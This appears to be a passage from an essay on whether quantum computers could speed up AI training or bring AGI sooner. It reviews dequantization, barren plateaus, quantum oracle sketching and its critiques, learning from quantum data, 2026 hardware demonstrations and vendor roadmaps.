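The last condition comes from a discovery by Ewin Tang. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that seemed exponentially faster than any classical one. In 2018 Tang found a classical algorithm that removed the exponential gap.

The quantum algorithm required a memory arranged so that it could quickly load any user's ratings into a superposition. Tang realised that the same arrangement lets a classical computer quickly pick ratings at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked. If a few dozen factors, such as a liking for comedies, explain most people's ratings, a modest random sample of users and products is enough to estimate those factors. The running time then depends on the number of factors and hardly at all on the number of users.

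Tang and others found similar classical methods for clustering and for some linear systems. These methods can still be much slower than the quantum ones, so a polynomial quantum advantage may remain. But the ten-trillion-fold handicap cancels out that kind of advantage on problems of ordinary size.

### Quantum neural networks

Another approach is to replace the neural network with a quantum circuit whose gates have adjustable settings, and to train it by gradient descent. Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed in 2018 that this often fails on a "barren plateau", where changing any setting makes almost no difference to the error. In a large random circuit, the typical effect of a change shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. With 60 qubits it is around one part in a billion, and because every measurement is partly random, detecting it takes about 10¹⁸ runs. At a million runs a second,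 one adjustment would take more than 30,000 years. Ordinary neural networks have the same trouble learning parity rules, but those are an unusual kind of problem, while barren plateaus affect quantum circuits in general.

Designers can avoid barren plateaus by restricting the circuit, for example by keeping it shallow or building in symmetries. In 2023 Marco Cerezo and colleagues found that the restrictions that make a circuit trainable usually also let a classical computer simulate it, sometimes after a quantum device has supplied initial measurements. They observed this pattern in known examples but did not prove that it always holds. In 2024 Joseph Bowles and colleagues tested 12 popular quantum models on small classification tasks and found that standard classical models generally did better.

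These tests had to be small enough to simulate, so a large quantum network may do better than they suggest. Harrow pointed out on the panel that modern AI mostly relies on methods nobody can prove correct, and that quantum methods of this kind are hard to develop without large machines to test them on. Aaronson replied to a similar point that a quantum method has to beat the best classical method, and that many papers include no such comparison.

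### A small memory for a large data set

The best evidence for a quantum advantage in machine learning comes from *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026). It proves that a small quantum computer can learn from a huge data set without QRAM, looking at each item once and then discarding it. *When AI meets quantum information* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, cites this result as an answer to the long-standing worry about data loading.

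The proof covers three tasks: estimating a property of the solution to a large linear system, sorting items into two classes, and summarising many measurements of an item in one informative number. If each item has D features, the number of qubits the quantum computer needs grows only as a power of log D. A classical machine given the same number of samples fails if its memory is limited to about D^0.99. The proof assumes that quantum mechanics is correct, but not that any computational problem is hard.

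The method, quantum oracle sketching, builds each quantum query out of ordinary data. In Grover's search for a prize in one of four boxes, each query reversed the sign of the amplitude for the box with the prize. Suppose the computer cannot make that query, but receives reports, each on whether a randomly chosen box contains the prize. An amplitude can have a direction, like the hand of a clock, and half a turn reverses its sign.

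1. When a report says that a box contains the prize, the computer turns that box's amplitude by 1.8 degrees. It ignores reports of empty boxes.
2. It discards the report and waits for the next one.
3. After 400 reports, about 100 have concerned the box with the prize, so its amplitude has turned by about 180 degrees. This has nearly the same effect as the query.

A billion boxes would need only 30 qubits, plus some working space, but many more reports. The number of reports grows as N × Q² for N boxes and Q queries. Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* explains that Q is squared because probabilities are the squares of amplitudes. Oracle sketching is therefore no use for Grover's search, which makes about √N queries and would need about N² reports, while a classical searcher would probably see the prize within a few times N reports. The method helps when the quantum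 algorithm needs very few queries. At the end, the computer's measurements yield a compact classical model that can classify any number of new items.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the memory savings on real data, including film reviews and gene activity in blood cells. The quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. Classical methods that also process data as they arrive needed to store about 10,000 times as many numbers to do equally well, and methods that keep the whole data set needed to store about a million times as many. These figures come from classical calculations that used the quantum algorithm's proven guarantees to predict its final performance, without simulating the full circuits. Zhao and colleagues allowed every method unlimited time and samples, and they did not test classical methods designed for these data sets.

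The result does not conflict with the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem, which concerns random bits. Zhao and colleagues prove their classical limits using specially constructed data with hidden correlations. Film reviews may be easier for classical machines than those data sets.

The advantage would also do little for current AI training. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical machine with enough memory to hold the data takes a comparable number of steps and may be faster in practice. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens would fit on about six large hard drives. A quantum computer performing 20,000 operations a second, with one token per operation, would need 57 years to process them once, although it might be able to do many of the operations in parallel. The theorems cover linear methods applied to sparse, well-behaved data, and nobody has extended them to training a language model. They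 may matter more for particle colliders and telescopes, which can produce data faster than anyone can store it.

### Replies to the result

Two papers from autumn 2026 examine the limits of such memory advantages. Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, points out that the quantum computer must receive samples while it is running and keep its state intact throughout. Many current services instead take a complete program, run it and return the results. Markidis therefore compiled the operations in advance and tested the method on matching related DNA sequences. The method needed relatively few samples, but its circuits were too long for current machines. Compiling in advance also loses the proven memory advantage, because the list of operations takes up memory.

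Voronova (2026), in *Four Ways to Stream*, shows that several other quantum memory advantages depend on the order of the data. Suppose a machine first sees a secret bit for each of n people. It then sees pairs of people, each with a claim about whether their bits match, and must decide whether the claims are all true or all false. A classical machine has to remember about √n bits, while a quantum one needs only about log n qubits. But if the bits and pairs arrive in random order, a classical machine sees a pair almost immediately, and can remember it and wait for those two people's bits. Oracle sketching avoids this objection because its samples are already random.

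Voronova also proves that reading a quantum memory can destroy the state stored in it. In a related problem, answering m questions therefore takes a number of qubits proportional to m, at least up to a certain m. Oracle sketching can answer unlimited questions only because its tasks have enough structure for the answers to fit into a small classical model.

### Learning from quantum data

Quantum computers have a clearer advantage when the data are themselves quantum. Measuring one property of a particle can destroy information about another. Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues showed in 2022 that a computer can avoid some of this loss by storing two copies of a quantum state and measuring them together. For certain properties of n qubits, the number of copies this method needs grows in proportion to n, whereas measuring one copy at a time takes exponentially many. They demonstrated an advantage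 with 40 superconducting qubits. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that this advantage carries over to language or images, which are not quantum states.

The same issue affects quantum learning of classical rules. Chatterjee (2026), in *The Quantum Learning Menagerie*, surveys cases in which a quantum learner is faster. In one well-known case, Nader Bshouty and Jeffrey Jackson found a fast way to learn rules like the housing clerk's, with any reasonable number of sets of conditions. Their learner receives a superposition of all the possible forms with their stamps, but a housing office supplies stamped forms one at a time.

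Srinivasan Arunachalam and Ronald de Wolf proved in 2016 that, even with quantum examples, a quantum learner that must cope with every distribution of inputs needs as many examples as a classical one, up to a constant factor. A quantum computer would therefore not by itself let a language model learn from as little data as a child does.

A quantum computer could, however, produce new training data. On the panel, Andrew Childs called simulating quantum systems probably the most compelling known use for quantum computers. A large one might calculate molecular properties that classical approximations get wrong, and an ordinary neural network could then learn from the results, as AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures. If each calculation took an hour, one machine would produce fewer than 9,000 examples a year. That could be valuable in chemistry, though Childs warned that classical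 methods there are already very good. AGI does not depend on these calculations, because people can't do them in their heads.

### The machines of late 2026

IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* describes three demonstrations from July 2026. In one, researchers from IBM and the University of Chicago used 70 logical qubits to run a computation that is beyond leading classical simulations. They discarded the runs in which built-in checks revealed an error, which made each operation about ten times as reliable. This works for short computations, but in a long one nearly every run would contain an error, so the machine would have to correct errors as it went. The task was to produce random samples from a circuit, which has no obvious use in AI training.

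In another demonstration, IBM (2026) and the company Algorithmiq simulated an irregular quantum material. The problem had been public for eight months, but no classical method had reliably solved it across the whole range studied, and different classical methods gave conflicting results. *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* (Greene, 2026) reports that IBM has invited others to prove its claims wrong. Better classical methods have matched some earlier results that were claimed to show quantum advantage.

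*Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms* (2026) reports that Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran HHL and an optimisation method called QAOA. The largest QAOA run used 12 logical qubits, made from 97 physical ones, and 2,132 two-qubit gates. It did better than random guessing. Error-corrected circuits with up to eight logical qubits did about as well as the same circuits without error correction, so the correction roughly made up for the extra errors it introduced. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) adds that the runs used fault-tolerant components but did not show that the whole computation was fault-tolerant.

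Quantum computers are quickly becoming more reliable. Quantinuum's Helios machine has 98 trapped-ion qubits. *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the machine's logical errors fell about 12-fold, on average, with each step up in the error-correcting code, and that speed is now the constraint. Low speed is a serious problem for AI training. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that trapped-ion gates can be about a thousand times slower than superconducting ones.

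### Could the hardware arrive in time?

IBM's roadmap includes Starling, a machine planned for 2029 that would have 200 logical qubits and run 100 million gates, and a successor from 2033 with 2,000 logical qubits and a billion gates. Quantinuum plans to have a universal, fully fault-tolerant machine by 2030, according to a press release listed in *ECCentric* (2025), a study of error-correcting codes. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AGI in 2050, if it comes this century, with a 25% chance by 2039. If the companies keep to their schedules, the first fault-tolerant quantum computers will probably exist before AGI does.

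Planned quantum computers will be far too small to help with training. IBM's 2033 machine is meant to run a billion gates in one computation, while an H100 does a billion operations in half a microsecond. Even if the IBM machine could test a candidate with a single gate, which is very generous, Grover's search could cover only about 10¹⁸ candidates in a billion gates. If a classical computer could also test one candidate per operation, rented H100s could search them all for about a dollar.

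An effect by 2050 is harder to rule out. Progress in classical chips may stall in the 2030s, quantum computers that use light might run much faster than superconducting ones, and large quantum computers would let researchers test new algorithms. But Aaronson said on the panel that nobody had matched the breakthroughs of Shor and Grover in 30 years. An AI system has already proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, so AI systems may find better quantum algorithms sooner than people would, though those systems will have been trained on classical chips.
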